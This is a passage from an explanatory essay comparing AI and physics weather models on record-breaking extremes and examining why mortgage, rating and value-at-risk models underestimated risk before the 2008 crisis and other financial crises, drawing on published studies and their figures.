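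A neural network layer computes Wh + b, where h is its input, W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants. Training adjusts the weights so that familiar patterns produce large values of Wh. Unfamiliar inputs produce smaller values, so h shrinks from layer to layer and the constants increasingly determine the output.

The two results differ because the inputs were unfamiliar in different ways. Xu and colleagues studied inputs that grow ever larger in one direction, while Kang and colleagues studied inputs, such as distorted photographs, that lack the patterns the network responds to. The second case is more worrying for a network trained on a calm record. The average crisis rate in such a record is zero, so a network that predicts that average when conditions become strange will give a crisis the lowest probability just when it has become most likely. The cyclone forecasts were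 similar in that they shifted towards familiar pressures, but Sun and colleagues did not trace this to the same mechanism, and the tendency Kang and colleagues found has exceptions.

### Local records

Nobody has repeated the cyclone experiment on the leading AI models, but researchers have tested many of them on weather that broke local records. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, identified the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest winds in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each patch of land and calendar month. They then searched 2020 for values that broke these records and found 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. These are far from independent, since one heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring patches.

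Researchers compared GraphCast, FuXi and Huawei's Pangu-Weather with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. HRES solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere, which apply equally to record-breaking and other weather. Across all weather, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models forecast wind better. For record-breaking events, HRES was more accurate than all three at nearly every lead time, with its largest advantage in forecasts for the next few days.

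The AI models underestimated both how often records occurred and how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather beat the old record, as if their forecasts could not go far above the highest value in the training data. The models also tended to miss the same records. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because the models share training data, in which case consulting several of them would add little protection.

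Judging forecasts only on days that turned out extreme can reward a forecaster who exaggerates, like Lerch and colleagues' "extremist". Zhang and colleagues guarded against this in three ways. They reported errors over all days and found no sign that HRES did well on records at the expense of exaggerated forecasts on other days. They also compared precision, the share of predicted records that occurred, with recall, the share of actual records that the model predicted. HRES had the better combination, even after they shifted each model's forecasts up and down to find its best trade-off. Finally, they compared errors on cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had smaller errors, though on far fewer cases.

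### Is a forecast of the average a fair test?

Two studies from October 2026 dispute the conclusion that AI models cannot go beyond their records. Each AI model in Zhang and colleagues' comparison gives a single forecast. GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, which teaches a model to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained to minimise absolute error, which teaches a model to predict the median. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that even a perfect forecast of the average falls short on days selected for being extreme, and that the shortfall is larger on more extreme days.

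Suppose temperatures follow a normal distribution and 80% of their variance is predictable three days ahead. An ideal forecast of the average captures all of the predictable variance and none of the rest. On days that turn out 10°C above normal, it will have predicted 8°C above normal on average, because extreme heat usually has unpredictable causes as well as predictable ones. On days 15°C above normal, it will have predicted 12°C on average. The shortfall grows from 2°C to 3°C even though the forecast has not failed to extrapolate.

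The objection weakens the evidence from growing errors, but it doesn't explain why HRES did better. In the same example, a perfect physics model run once would also average 8°C and 12°C on those days, with more scatter, so HRES's lead must have another cause. HRES may really be better at predicting extremes. It may also be biased slightly warm, since Zhang and colleagues found that it predicted a few too many heat records at short lead times. The reference data may matter too. Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined single forecasts for 2020 and found that changing only the data set used as the truth can reverse the ranking of models. Zhang and colleagues repeated their test with one reference for all models, but that reference was HRES's own estimate of the current weather, which may favour HRES.

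A fairer test uses ensembles, sets of forecasts that each describe one possible outcome. If 10 of 50 forecasts break a record, the ensemble gives it a probability of 20%. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared two AI ensembles, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with the European Centre's physics ensemble for 2022. They also tested the physics ensemble after a standard statistical correction. On heat records over land they found:

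| | Physics ensemble | Physics ensemble, corrected | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records observed for each one expected, three days ahead (ideal: 1) | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Improvement in Brier score over the physics ensemble, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Share of records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

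The top row shows the occurrence ratio from tail calibration. The physics ensemble gave heat records too low a probability, while the AI ensembles were close to correct. Correcting the physics ensemble removed most of its complete misses, which suggests that much of its error came from too little spread between its forecasts. But the corrected ensemble predicted too many records.

Wessel and colleagues' design favours WeatherNext 2 in one respect. They count records against 1979 to 2017, but the version of WeatherNext 2 that produced the public archive of 2022 forecasts was trained on data up to 2021, so some of the "records" may have had a precedent in its training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoid this by counting records against 1979 to 2021. The four AI ensembles they tested forecast record heat and cold better than the physics ensemble at almost every lead time, even when the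 record was broken by a wide margin. For wind, the AI ensembles' advantage shrank as the margin and the lead time grew.

The two studies disagree about the physics ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that it predicted too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted too many of the most extreme ones. They used different reference data and thresholds, so neither finding is conclusive. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 published papers, excluding preprints such as these, and judge that physics models are still better at predicting records. They add that almost all of the evidence for this comes from AI models that give a single forecast.

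These results seriously challenge any general claim that AI models fail beyond their records, but they conflict with the cyclone experiment less than they may seem to. A record temperature for London can be ordinary for a summer day in southern Spain, and a global model has learned from both places. The local records of 2022 therefore mostly test whether a model can apply what it learned in one place to another, which FourCastNet could also do to some extent. Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical storms from the training data for the whole world, so the model had no other region to learn them from.

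*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) is the closest equivalent of that test for a newer kind of model, StormGen, which generates rainfall from storms. The researchers withheld the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, and StormGen still generated many storms in the withheld range. However, it was given each storm's initial rainfall and an instruction to produce an extreme storm. The result shows that a generative model can produce storms beyond the range of its training data when instructed to, but not whether it would give them the right probability unprompted.

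### Right place, wrong strength

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three newer ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones of at least Category 1. The models were GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, which is the model behind WeatherNext 2. Of the storms, 125 occurred from 2021 to 2023 and 53 in 2025. Each model produced about 50 versions of each 15-day forecast.

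The AI models were better at predicting where a storm would go. For each storm, Chalumeau and colleagues turned the predicted positions into a probability map and scored the map by its value at the storm's actual position. In 2025, FGN beat the physics ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms with enough data to score, and GenCast beat it on 78%. GenCast beat it on 68% of the earlier storms, and FourCastNet 3 on 58%.

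In 2025, both FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the average error of the physics ensemble stayed below 10%. The AI ensembles also had too little spread, so the actual wind too often exceeded every forecast they produced. Forecasters relying on them would have had a better idea of where to send help but would have underestimated the damage.

The training data, from ERA5, contained many strong cyclones, so missing storms cannot be the main reason. But ERA5 makes the peak winds of tropical cyclones too weak, and a model that copies it faithfully will do the same. FGN and GenCast had some further training on the European Centre's operational data, which have stronger winds, yet their storms remained closer to ERA5's. Chalumeau and colleagues say the original training data may still influence the models, but they do not call this the cause. A record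 that contains disasters can therefore still lead to an underestimate of their size if they were measured badly.

The models did reproduce the way wind rises as pressure falls. The rank correlation between wind and pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, against −0.88 in the reference data. Their storms are too weak but have a realistic structure, so correcting their strength might fix much of the error. An important limitation is that the study includes only periods when a cyclone existed, so it cannot show whether the models predict cyclones that never form.

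Messori and colleagues report another case in which AI models predicted an event's location better than its strength. In December 2022 a cold front crossed the American High Plains, and temperatures fell by more than 34°C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and location better than the operational physics models, which moved it too slowly, but the AI models failed to show how sharp the front was.

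### Noise that cannot make a fat tail

Ensembles of this kind start from random noise, usually Gaussian, and a network turns each draw of noise into a possible outcome. For fat-tailed quantities, this creates a problem that more training data cannot fix. Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2020), in *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows*, proved that a broad class of such generators cannot turn thin-tailed noise into a fat-tailed output if there is a limit on how steeply the output can change with the noise.

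The reason is simple in one dimension. Let Z be the noise and g the generator, and suppose that a change of one unit in Z never changes the output by more than K. An output larger than x then requires a value of Z at least (x − |g(0)|)/K away from zero, so

P(|g(Z)| > x) ≤ P(|Z| > (x − |g(0)|)/K).

The right-hand side shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2K²), far faster than x^(−1.5), the rate for Pareto losses with exponent 1.5. A generator needs a K of about 32 to match both the median of those losses, about 1.6, and the level that one loss in a thousand exceeds, which is 100. Under the Pareto distribution, about one loss in 32,000 exceeds 1,000. To produce such a loss, this generator would need a noise value 31 standard deviations from zero, which will never happen in practice. A larger K only moves the failure further out, and chaining many steps, as GenCast does, raises the limit but keeps it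 finite. To fix this, Jaini and colleagues start from noise that already has a fat tail.

This limit matters little for heat because temperatures don't have fat tails, so the good results on heat records don't contradict it. Financial losses often do have fat tails, so a lender who simulated them with such a generator could get losses that are too small far out in the tail, even with several crashes in the training data.

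## Did mortgage models fail in 2008 because their data held no housing crash?

Before 2008, American banks sold investors securities backed by pools of mortgages. Many of the mortgages were subprime, meaning loans to people with poor credit histories. Rating agencies used statistical models to estimate how many borrowers would default, and rated most of the securities almost risk-free. House prices began to fall in 2006. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011), a history of the ratings that draws on 87 interviews, reports that by the end of 2009 lenders were foreclosing on 16% of subprime mortgages and borrowers were behind on another 25%.

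Mortgage models had learned mostly from years of rising prices, which contributed to their underestimating risk before 2008. But lenders and rating agencies also made errors that data from an earlier crash would not have prevented.

### From a borrower to a rating

A default model estimates the chance that a loan ends in default in a given month if it has lasted that long. In a common form, the proportional hazards model, this chance is

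h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …),

where h₀(t) depends only on the age of the loan and the x's describe the borrower, the loan and the economy. Modellers estimate the coefficients from past loans. A loan can also end early because the borrower sells the house or refinances, so they fit a second equation for that.

The most important variable is how much the borrower owes compared with the house's current value. Someone who loses a job while owing $180,000 on a $200,000 house can sell it and repay the loan. If the house is worth only $150,000, selling it leaves a $30,000 debt, and foreclosure becomes much more likely. Price changes therefore barely affect defaults while most owners could sell for more than they owe, but defaults rise steeply once many owe more than their houses are worth.

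To turn loans into securities, a bank pools them and divides the claims on the borrowers' payments into slices called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs the first losses, and the top tranche loses money only after losses have used up every tranche below it. About four-fifths of a typical subprime security was rated AAA, the highest rating.

According to MacKenzie, the agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) gave a slice that rating only if it could survive the default rates of the Great Depression, adjusted for the type of loan. If ordinary mortgages were tested against a default rate of 10%, risky subprime loans might be tested against 40%. So at this stage, the ratings drew on a record that contained a housing crisis.

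### Sensitivity to prices

Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, split the growth of foreclosures into two parts:

df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt,

where f is foreclosures, p is house prices and t is time. A forecaster can go wrong on df/dp, the sensitivity of foreclosures to prices, or on dp/dt, the path of prices. Underestimating the sensitivity makes the losses in a crash look too small, while too much confidence in rising prices makes the crash look too improbable.

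To test sensitivity to house prices, Gerardi and colleagues fitted default models to data available at the end of 2004 and then supplied the house prices that followed. Their national data covered subprime loans from 2000 to 2004 and included almost no price falls. The model predicted that 9.3% of the loans made in 2005 would default within three years, compared with 7.9% of those made in 2004. This 18% increase was in the right direction but far smaller than the actual increase.

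Part of the shortfall came from how the data treated refinancing. A struggling borrower might refinance twice and default on the third loan. The data would then show two successes and one failure, although a single household had lost its home. Gerardi and colleagues therefore also used property records from Massachusetts, which follow each owner from purchase to sale or foreclosure. The records start in 1990 and cover the aftermath of a regional crash, in which prices fell by more than 20% between 1988 and 1992. This allowed the researchers to fit a model with and without a crash in the data and compare its predictions for subprime buyers up to the end of 2007:

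| Data used to fit the model | Housing crash in the data? | Share of actual foreclosures predicted, 2004 buyers | Share predicted, 2005 buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004 | No | about 85% | 63% |
| 1990–2004 | Yes | just over half | about a third |

The model fitted to the calm 2000–2004 data did better than the one fitted to the longer record. It captured how foreclosures fall as owners build up equity, and its exponential form extended that curve to owners who owed more than their houses were worth. Gerardi and colleagues note that a linear model could not have done this. The longer record contained a crash but few subprime buyers. In it, subprime buyers were 3.4 times as likely to face foreclosure as otherwise similar buyers, compared with 5.5 times in the 2000–2004 data.

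Adding data from a crash made the forecast worse, which suggests that missing data was not the only problem. Recent data on the right kind of borrower were more useful for estimating sensitivity than data from a crash among mostly different borrowers. The test does not show whether the longer record would have led anyone to expect a crash, because both versions of the model were given the true path of prices.

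### The path of prices

Gerardi and colleagues also read what analysts at five investment banks were writing at the time. In August 2005, analysts at one bank gave probabilities to five paths for house prices:

| Change in house prices | Probability |
|---|---|
| 11% a year throughout | 15% |
| 8% a year throughout | 15% |
| Slowing to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% |
| No change for three years, then 5% a year | 15% |
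| "Meltdown": −5% a year for three years, then 5% a year | 5% |

The analysts gave the meltdown scenario a probability of only 5% and predicted that investors would lose 17.1% of the original value of the loans if it happened. House prices fell slightly faster than in that scenario, and by 2008 the market for insurance on such securities implied losses of 18.3%, close to the analysts' prediction.

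One crash cannot prove that the bank's 5% was too low. For the 30 or so calm years in the national price series, the Jeffreys estimate is 1.6% a year, or about 5% over three years. That is close to the bank's figure, but the 95% upper bound for the same record is 26% over three years. At a probability of 5%, the meltdown adds less than 0.9 percentage points to the expected loss, and at 26% it adds 4.4. Investors could not tell from the record which probability was nearer the truth, and those who relied on the 5% had no protection if it was wrong.

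Other analysts were more confident on less evidence. In December 2005, analysts at another bank called the risk of a national fall "remote", noting that prices had not fallen over any year since at least 1992. Thirteen years without a fall are compatible with a yearly risk of up to 21%. A third bank pointed out that prices had fallen many times after adjusting for inflation. Some evidence of falling prices was therefore available, but few analysts used it.

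Analysts also knew that the data behind their models included no price falls. For that reason, one bank declined in June 2005 to project losses for price growth below 2.5% a year, though by December it was modelling steep falls. Differences between cities supplied some of the missing evidence. A bank reported in April 2006 that in Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen only 6% since the loans began, 20% of borrowers were behind on their payments. In Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen 87%, the figure was 2%. Gerardi and colleagues later extended the bank's curve of delinquency against price growth to a 20% fall in prices and got a delinquency rate of 35%, close to the actual 37%. They had the benefit of hindsight, but the data were available in 2006.

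The rating agencies did worse at estimating how much losses would rise if house prices fell. In September 2005, S&P simulated prices falling 30% for half of a mortgage pool and 10% for the other half. It predicted lifetime losses of 5.8% and no defaults on any slice with an investment-grade rating (BBB− or higher). A bank that ran the same scenario predicted losses more than twice as large. Both had loan data going back only to 1998, so S&P's lower figure probably came from its model and assumptions, not from a shorter record.

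Fitch, another agency, assumed that the calm record would continue. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) quotes an account of a March 2007 conference call with Fitch by Robert Rodriguez, head of the investment firm First Pacific Advisors. Fitch's staff told one of his colleagues that their model relied on credit scores and on house prices rising by a few per cent a year, as they had for 50 years. They said the model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for a long time. If prices fell by 1% or 2% a year, the models "would break down completely", and the damage might reach AAA securities. This is one participant's account, but it is the most direct evidence that an agency could not model a crash because it had assumed that prices would rise.

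### When lenders stop asking questions

A model can also fail because people change their behaviour after its data ends. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, fitted a default model to subprime loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold relatively few of their loans to investors. The model predicted too few defaults on later loans, and the error grew as lenders sold more of them. It already predicted too few for loans made between 2001 and 2004, while house prices were still rising, so the crash cannot be the whole explanation.

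Rajan and colleagues blame the models' failure on a loss of "soft" information, which a lender can learn but cannot prove to an investor, such as whether a borrower is likely to lose a job. Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score. Fifty have secure jobs and a 5% chance of default, while the other 50 have insecure jobs and a 25% chance. A lender who keeps the loans has good reason to interview the applicants and lend only to those with secure jobs, so the recorded default rate for that score is 5%. If the lender can sell the loans to investors who see only the score, interviews cost money without raising the sale price. The lender then accepts all 100 applicants, and the default rate rises to 15%. A model trained on the earlier loans still predicts 5%, because the applicants' credit scores are the same as before.

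This is a regime change and an example of what economists call the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a statistical relationship estimated under one set of rules may not hold under another, because people adapt to the new rules. Once investors used credit scores to price loans, lenders had less reason to look beyond the scores. Modelers could not have foreseen this by collecting data on more loans made before the change.

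Two findings support this explanation. Credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the house price explained 3% of the variation in interest rates on new loans in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006, which suggests that lenders were using less other information. The model's errors were also larger for borrowers with low scores, large loans or few documents, for whom an interview would have been most useful.

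Rajan and colleagues also ran a placebo test to check whether their model would fail on any new data. They fitted it to low-documentation loans from part of the early period and predicted defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000, when lenders still sold relatively few of them. The errors averaged about zero, so the model could predict defaults on new loans while lenders behaved as before.

Finally, they refitted the model repeatedly on more recent loans and included the change in each state's house prices over the two years after a loan began. About half of the error remained. Lenders' behaviour may not explain all of that half, because a state average hides local crashes and a model fitted to few price falls may underestimate their effect. Similarly, Gerardi and colleagues could not tell whether their own remaining error came from a hidden decline in lending standards or from a poor model of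 how steeply foreclosures rise as prices fall, and they knew of no research that had separated the two.

The recorded features of the loans explain little of the rise in defaults. The share of subprime loans that defaulted within a year doubled from 4.6% for those made between 1999 and 2004 to 9.3% for those made in 2005 and 2006. Gerardi and colleagues fitted a model to the earlier loans, and when applied to the recorded features of the later ones, it predicted no significant rise. They mainly blamed house prices and found little support for the view that loan sales caused the crisis. The disagreement with Rajan and colleagues may be smaller than it looks. Gerardi and colleagues fitted their forecasting models to data up to 2004, when lenders were already selling many loans, so those models had probably captured some of the new behaviour.

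### How pooling multiplies an error

Modest errors about individual loans became enormous errors about securities. Suppose a pool contains 100 loans, and one of its slices fails if ten or more of them default. A bank then buys 100 such slices from different pools and creates a new security that fails if ten or more of the slices fail. This is a simple version of a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, a security made by pooling and slicing other debts. If all defaults are independent, the chances are:

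| | Each loan has a 5% chance of default | Each loan has a 6% chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| A slice fails | 2.8% | 7.8% |
| The repackaged security fails | about 0.05% | about 25% |

If each loan's chance of default is one percentage point higher than assumed, a slice is nearly three times as likely to fail, and the repackaged security is about 450 times as likely.

The independence assumption is unrealistic, because a fall in house prices affects many borrowers at once. If two bonds each have a chance p of defaulting, and the correlation between their defaults is ρ, the chance that both default is p² + ρp(1 − p). In an example from Coval and colleagues, p is 10% and the senior of two slices fails only if both bonds default. That slice has a 1% chance of failing if the correlation is zero, 2.8% if it is 0.2, and 10% if it is one, in which case pooling gives no protection.

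Data from calm periods can hide this correlation completely. Suppose the 100 loans in each pool have a 3% chance of default in nine periods out of ten and a 23% chance in the tenth, during a national crash. The average default rate is still 5%, but a slice now fails about 10% of the time instead of 2.8%, because it almost always fails in a crash. The repackaged security also fails 10% of the time, because the crash hits all the pools together. Someone with data from only the calm periods would see a 3% default rate and no correlation, and would estimate the chance of failure at 0.09% for a slice and practically zero for the repackaged security.

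Coval and colleagues simulated a more realistic version with 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and the correlation was 0.2 within a pool and zero between pools. The middle slice of each pool took losses between 6% and 12% and earned BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. When the researchers pooled the 40 middle slices and sliced them again, the new middle slice earned AAA. They then changed one assumption at a time:

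| Assumption | Top slice of an original pool | Middle slice after repackaging |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | AAA | AAA |
| Default chance 7.5% | AAA | BBB− |
| Default chance 10% | A+ | too risky for any rating |
| Correlation 0.4 | A+ | B+ |
| Correlation 0.6 | BBB− | C |

The simulation left out correlation between pools, which would have made the repackaged slices riskier. Coval and colleagues recommend a Bayesian approach that treats both the default chance and the correlation as uncertain. Even in the example with independent defaults, if the loans share a default chance that is equally likely to be 4% or 6%, a slice's chance of failing averages 4.2%, compared with 2.8% if the default chance is assumed to be 5%. Far fewer securities would have earned AAA ratings under this approach, even with the same data.

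### Where the correlation figure came from

The agencies had little evidence on how often mortgage securities would fail together, because so few had failed. One of MacKenzie's interviewees recalled that S&P tried to estimate the correlation but had too little data. S&P settled on 0.3 for securities backed by the same type of loan, the figure it already used for companies in the same industry, and Moody's used a similar one. A purely statistical estimate might have been lower, since the average correlation between losses on pairs of mortgage pools was 0.06 from 1995 to 2002. That period included a recession in which many more subprime borrowers fell behind, but house prices kept rising and most investors were unharmed.

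A better estimate was possible even without a crash in the data. Around 2006, CDO specialists at one rating agency tried modelling the mortgages underneath the securities and found a correlation of about 0.8 between slices. The correlation was high because a pool of mortgages from across the country has already averaged out most of the borrowers' individual bad luck. The remaining risk is mainly shared, and pooling the slices again cannot remove it. The specialists considered their method simplistic, and another group was responsible for the ratings, so they never wrote up the result.

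Rating agencies routinely examined the underlying assets when rating repackaged slices of company debt. For mortgages, one group rated the original securities, and another treated those securities much like company bonds. MacKenzie argues that both groups therefore counted the benefit of the same diversification. Financial incentives may have discouraged closer scrutiny, since one interviewee thought that a correlation of 0.5 would have made many of the repackaged securities unprofitable to create. But MacKenzie found no clear warning at the time that a correlation of 0.3 was too low, and some people in the industry thought it was too cautious for companies.

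### Expected and actual defaults

MacKenzie compares the three-year default chances that S&P's model assumed in June 2006 with what had happened by July 2009 to American subprime securities issued between 2005 and 2007:

| Original rating | Assumed chance of default | Actual share in default |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |
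| BBB− | 0.881% | 66.67% |

The periods do not match exactly, and all the securities went through the same crash, so the table is closer to one observation than to thousands. One crash does not prove that the model's estimate was wrong, since unlikely events sometimes happen. But the figures limit how high a probability of such a crash the model could have implied. If 29.21% of A-rated securities default in a crash, and their total chance of default is only 0.088%, the crash can have a probability of at most 0.3% over three years, or about once in 1,000 years. The bank that gave a meltdown a 5% chance was less optimistic. With the same defaults in a crash, its figure implies a default chance of about 1.5% for an A-rated security, 17 times what S&P's model assumed.

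The AAA slices of the original securities mostly avoided default, though agencies downgraded many. They had thick layers of protection below them and had passed a test based on the Great Depression. CDOs backed by such securities did far worse, and more than 80% of those issued in 2007 suffered an "event of default", which usually meant that their assets had lost so much value that even the top slices lacked full backing. The ratings that drew on a past crisis therefore held up better than those that relied on a correlation figure borrowed from companies. This only partly supports the missing-data explanation, because repackaging would have magnified errors from any cause.

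### How large should the AAA slices have been?

Luo, Tang and Wang (2009), in *A Little Knowledge Is A Dangerous Thing*, examined the effects of short histories and wrong model form separately. Their default model is similar to the one for mortgages but includes a hidden factor that raises or lowers every borrower's risk together. Leaving it out makes defaults look too independent. They simulated 25 years of data on 2,800 companies, so they knew the true risks, and then introduced one flaw at a time. They measured the effect on the default rate that a portfolio should exceed only 0.1% of the time, which is roughly what a AAA slice must survive:

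| Flaw | Underestimate of that default rate |
|---|---|
| Hidden factor left out | 5.4 percentage points |
| Only the last 10 years of data used | 5.4 points |
| Break in the default pattern ignored | 2.4 points |

Luo and colleagues also compared predictions from the calmest and the worst of several simulated histories, and the prediction from the calmest was 4.3 points lower. In this simulation, then, missing data and the wrong model form did about equal harm. The exact sizes are uncertain because each comparison rests on very few simulated histories. Using only five years of data did less harm than using ten, a result they left for later research.

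They then applied the model to 279 real CDOs issued between 1997 and 2004. With the hidden factor, the AAA slices would have been 12 percentage points smaller on average than the agency's model allowed. That difference comes from the hidden factor, which takes a long history to estimate, but the researchers did not vary the length of the history for the real securities, so it does not isolate the effect of missing data. They estimated the model from company defaults, not mortgages, yet it still gave some warning of later downgrades. Among the 103 CDOs backed by mortgages and similar assets, agencies later downgraded none of the five AAA slices the model ranked as safest and 80% of the ten it ranked as riskiest. However, its risk measure explained only 5% of the variation in how far the ratings fell.

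One of the 279 was Independence I, a CDO from 2000 that contained mortgage securities and other debts. Its AAA slice was 74.5% of the CDO, above the maximum of 70.8% under the agency's own model and 48.2% under the model with the hidden factor. By April 2009, Moody's and Fitch rated that slice junk.

Missing data cannot explain why a rating agency would allow more AAA debt than its own model did. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, found that this was normal. They studied 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three main agencies. On average, the AAA share of a CDO was 12.1 percentage points larger than the agency's model implied. The gap was largest in the fifth of CDOs where the model allowed the least AAA debt. For these, the model allowed 42.6% of the CDO to be AAA, and the actual share was 69.4%. There was almost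 no gap in the fifth where the model allowed the most.

Neither the experience of a CDO's managers nor its insurance and other protections explained the agency's additions, and CDOs with larger additions were later downgraded more severely. The agency also failed to apply its own standard for default risk. Before April 2007, only 1.4% of the AAA slices met its AAA standard, and most met only its AA standard. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its standards, the slices would have been rated BBB on average.

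Money is the obvious possible motive, since the companies that issued the securities paid for the ratings and could go to another agency. In an email that American regulators later found, an analyst at one agency wrote of a deal that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it." But such emails were few among the more than two million the regulators examined, and analysts may have believed some of the adjustments were right. Whatever the motive, the pattern of the additions is consistent with pressure to bring the AAA slice to a usual size.

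MacKenzie doubts that falling rating standards were the main reason the ratings of the original mortgage securities failed. Other researchers had found that, after allowing for changes in the loans, the share of a typical security rated below AAA shrank by about a fifth between mid-2005 and mid-2007, from about 24% to 19%. That change is small compared with default rates up to 300 times what S&P's model had assumed. The additions that Griffin and Tang found were much larger, but they concern CDOs, and the agency's model would have had errors even without them.

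### What a crash in the data would have changed

Nobody has divided the losses of 2008 among these causes, and the shares would not simply add up, because pooling multiplied the errors. If the record since 1975 had included one national fall in house prices, analysts could hardly have called another one remote, Fitch could not have built its model on steady growth, and S&P would have had evidence of mortgage securities failing together. The missing crash is therefore probably the main reason forecasters underestimated the probability of a national fall, although they also neglected the regional crashes they knew about.

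The lack of a housing crash in the data explains less of the error in predicting how many borrowers would default once prices fell. Some banks used data from calm periods to estimate those losses well, and allowing for house prices removed only about half of the error that Rajan and colleagues found. A crash in the data would not have made lenders keep interviewing borrowers whose loans they planned to sell, or stopped an agency that was already overriding its own model from doing so again.

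## Why are measured financial risks often lowest just before a crisis?

The mortgage data of 2005 contained no national fall in house prices. Stock and currency markets crash more often, so banks usually have data on several crashes in the assets they trade. But a common type of risk model uses only the last year or two of prices, so after even a short calm period its data contains no crashes.

One simple way to estimate value at risk is historical simulation. A computer takes a bank's current holdings, works out what they would have gained or lost on each of the last 500 trading days (about two years), and sorts the results. Since 1% of 500 is five, the 1% value at risk is roughly the fifth-worst loss.

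Suppose the five worst losses in a quiet window are 1.6%, 1.5%, 1.4%, 1.3% and 1.2% of the portfolio, and the risk estimate is the fifth-worst, 1.2%. A crash then brings eight days in a row with losses of 5%. After four of them, the estimate is still only 1.6%. The fifth day raises it to 5%, where it stays for about two years. Then the crash days leave the window one by one. When only four remain, the estimate drops to 1.6% overnight, and four trading days later it is back at 1.2%, even though the market may be just as dangerous as before.

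Another common method assumes that daily returns follow a normal distribution. The 1% value at risk is then about 2.33 times the volatility, which is the standard deviation of returns:

| Daily volatility | 1% value at risk | Chance of a fall of 5% or more in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.2% | practically zero |
| 2% | 4.7% | 0.6% |

If a risk model estimates volatility from recent prices, a calm market lowers both the estimated size of a bad loss and the estimated probability of a crash.

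### How calm adds to the danger

Banks use these estimates to decide how much risk to take. Suppose a bank has $50 million of its own money and limits its value at risk to $10 million. If daily volatility is 0.5%, the formula that assumes normally distributed returns lets it hold $860 million of assets, nearly all bought with borrowed money. If volatility is 2%, it can hold only $215 million. If prices then fall by 6%, the bank loses $52 million on the larger portfolio and becomes insolvent, but would lose only $13 million on the smaller one.

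The limit also forces the bank to sell at the worst time. If volatility rises from 0.5% to 2%, the bank must sell three-quarters of its assets. When many banks sell together, prices fall further and volatility rises again. The economist Hyman Minsky summed up the idea in the 1970s as "stability is destabilizing". A calm record leads to a low estimate of risk, which permits more borrowing, which makes the next fall worse.

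Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (*Learning from History*, 2018) tested this idea on stock prices from 60 countries, going as far back as 1800, and a database of 259 banking crises. They measured each country's yearly volatility from monthly returns and compared it with a slow-moving trend calculated only from earlier years. The level of volatility did not predict crises once they allowed for inflation, public debt and other factors, but long spells of unusually low volatility did. If volatility averaged one percentage point below its trend for five years, the probability of a crisis starting rose by about one percentage point. That is a large increase for a typical rich country, where the probability is about 2.7% a year, or one banking crisis every 37 years.

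The effect was weaker when volatility had been low for only a year (0.64 points), which fits the idea that people need time to grow confident and borrow. More recent data support the same explanation. In 37 countries since the 1960s, credit booms tended to follow low volatility, and in 31 countries since the 1980s, financial firms tended to borrow more relative to their own capital after volatility had been low.

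Low volatility is a useful but far from reliable warning signal. It ranks a year in which a crisis began as riskier than a year in which none did 76% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Forecasts for 1981 to 2010, each based only on earlier years, were also more accurate than assuming the same probability of a crisis every year. But Danielsson and colleagues found no link between low volatility and crises before 1914, when few people owned shares and most banks were partnerships. They also found none in a smaller sample of 24 countries from 1967 to 2006, which they attributed to the small number of crises. And since nobody can assign volatility at random, some other cause, such as general optimism, may produce both the calm and the borrowing.

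Danielsson (2022), in *Perceived and actual risk*, distinguishes the risk that models measure from the risk that exists. While a bubble grows, prices rise smoothly, so measured risk falls even as actual risk rises. After the crash, measured risk jumps just as actual risk declines. The models therefore underestimate risk before a crisis and overestimate it afterward. Using a longer period of past data would keep old crashes in the estimate, and so limit borrowing in quiet years, but the estimate would also respond more slowly to new dangers.

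### Probabilities for events a model has never seen

A risk model will give a probability for almost any loss, including losses far larger than any in its data. Danielsson's *When risk models hallucinate* (VoxEU, 2024) uses the AI term "hallucination" for what happens when a model estimates the likelihood of extremes absent from its training data. The estimate looks as precise as any other, but it comes almost entirely from the model's assumptions.

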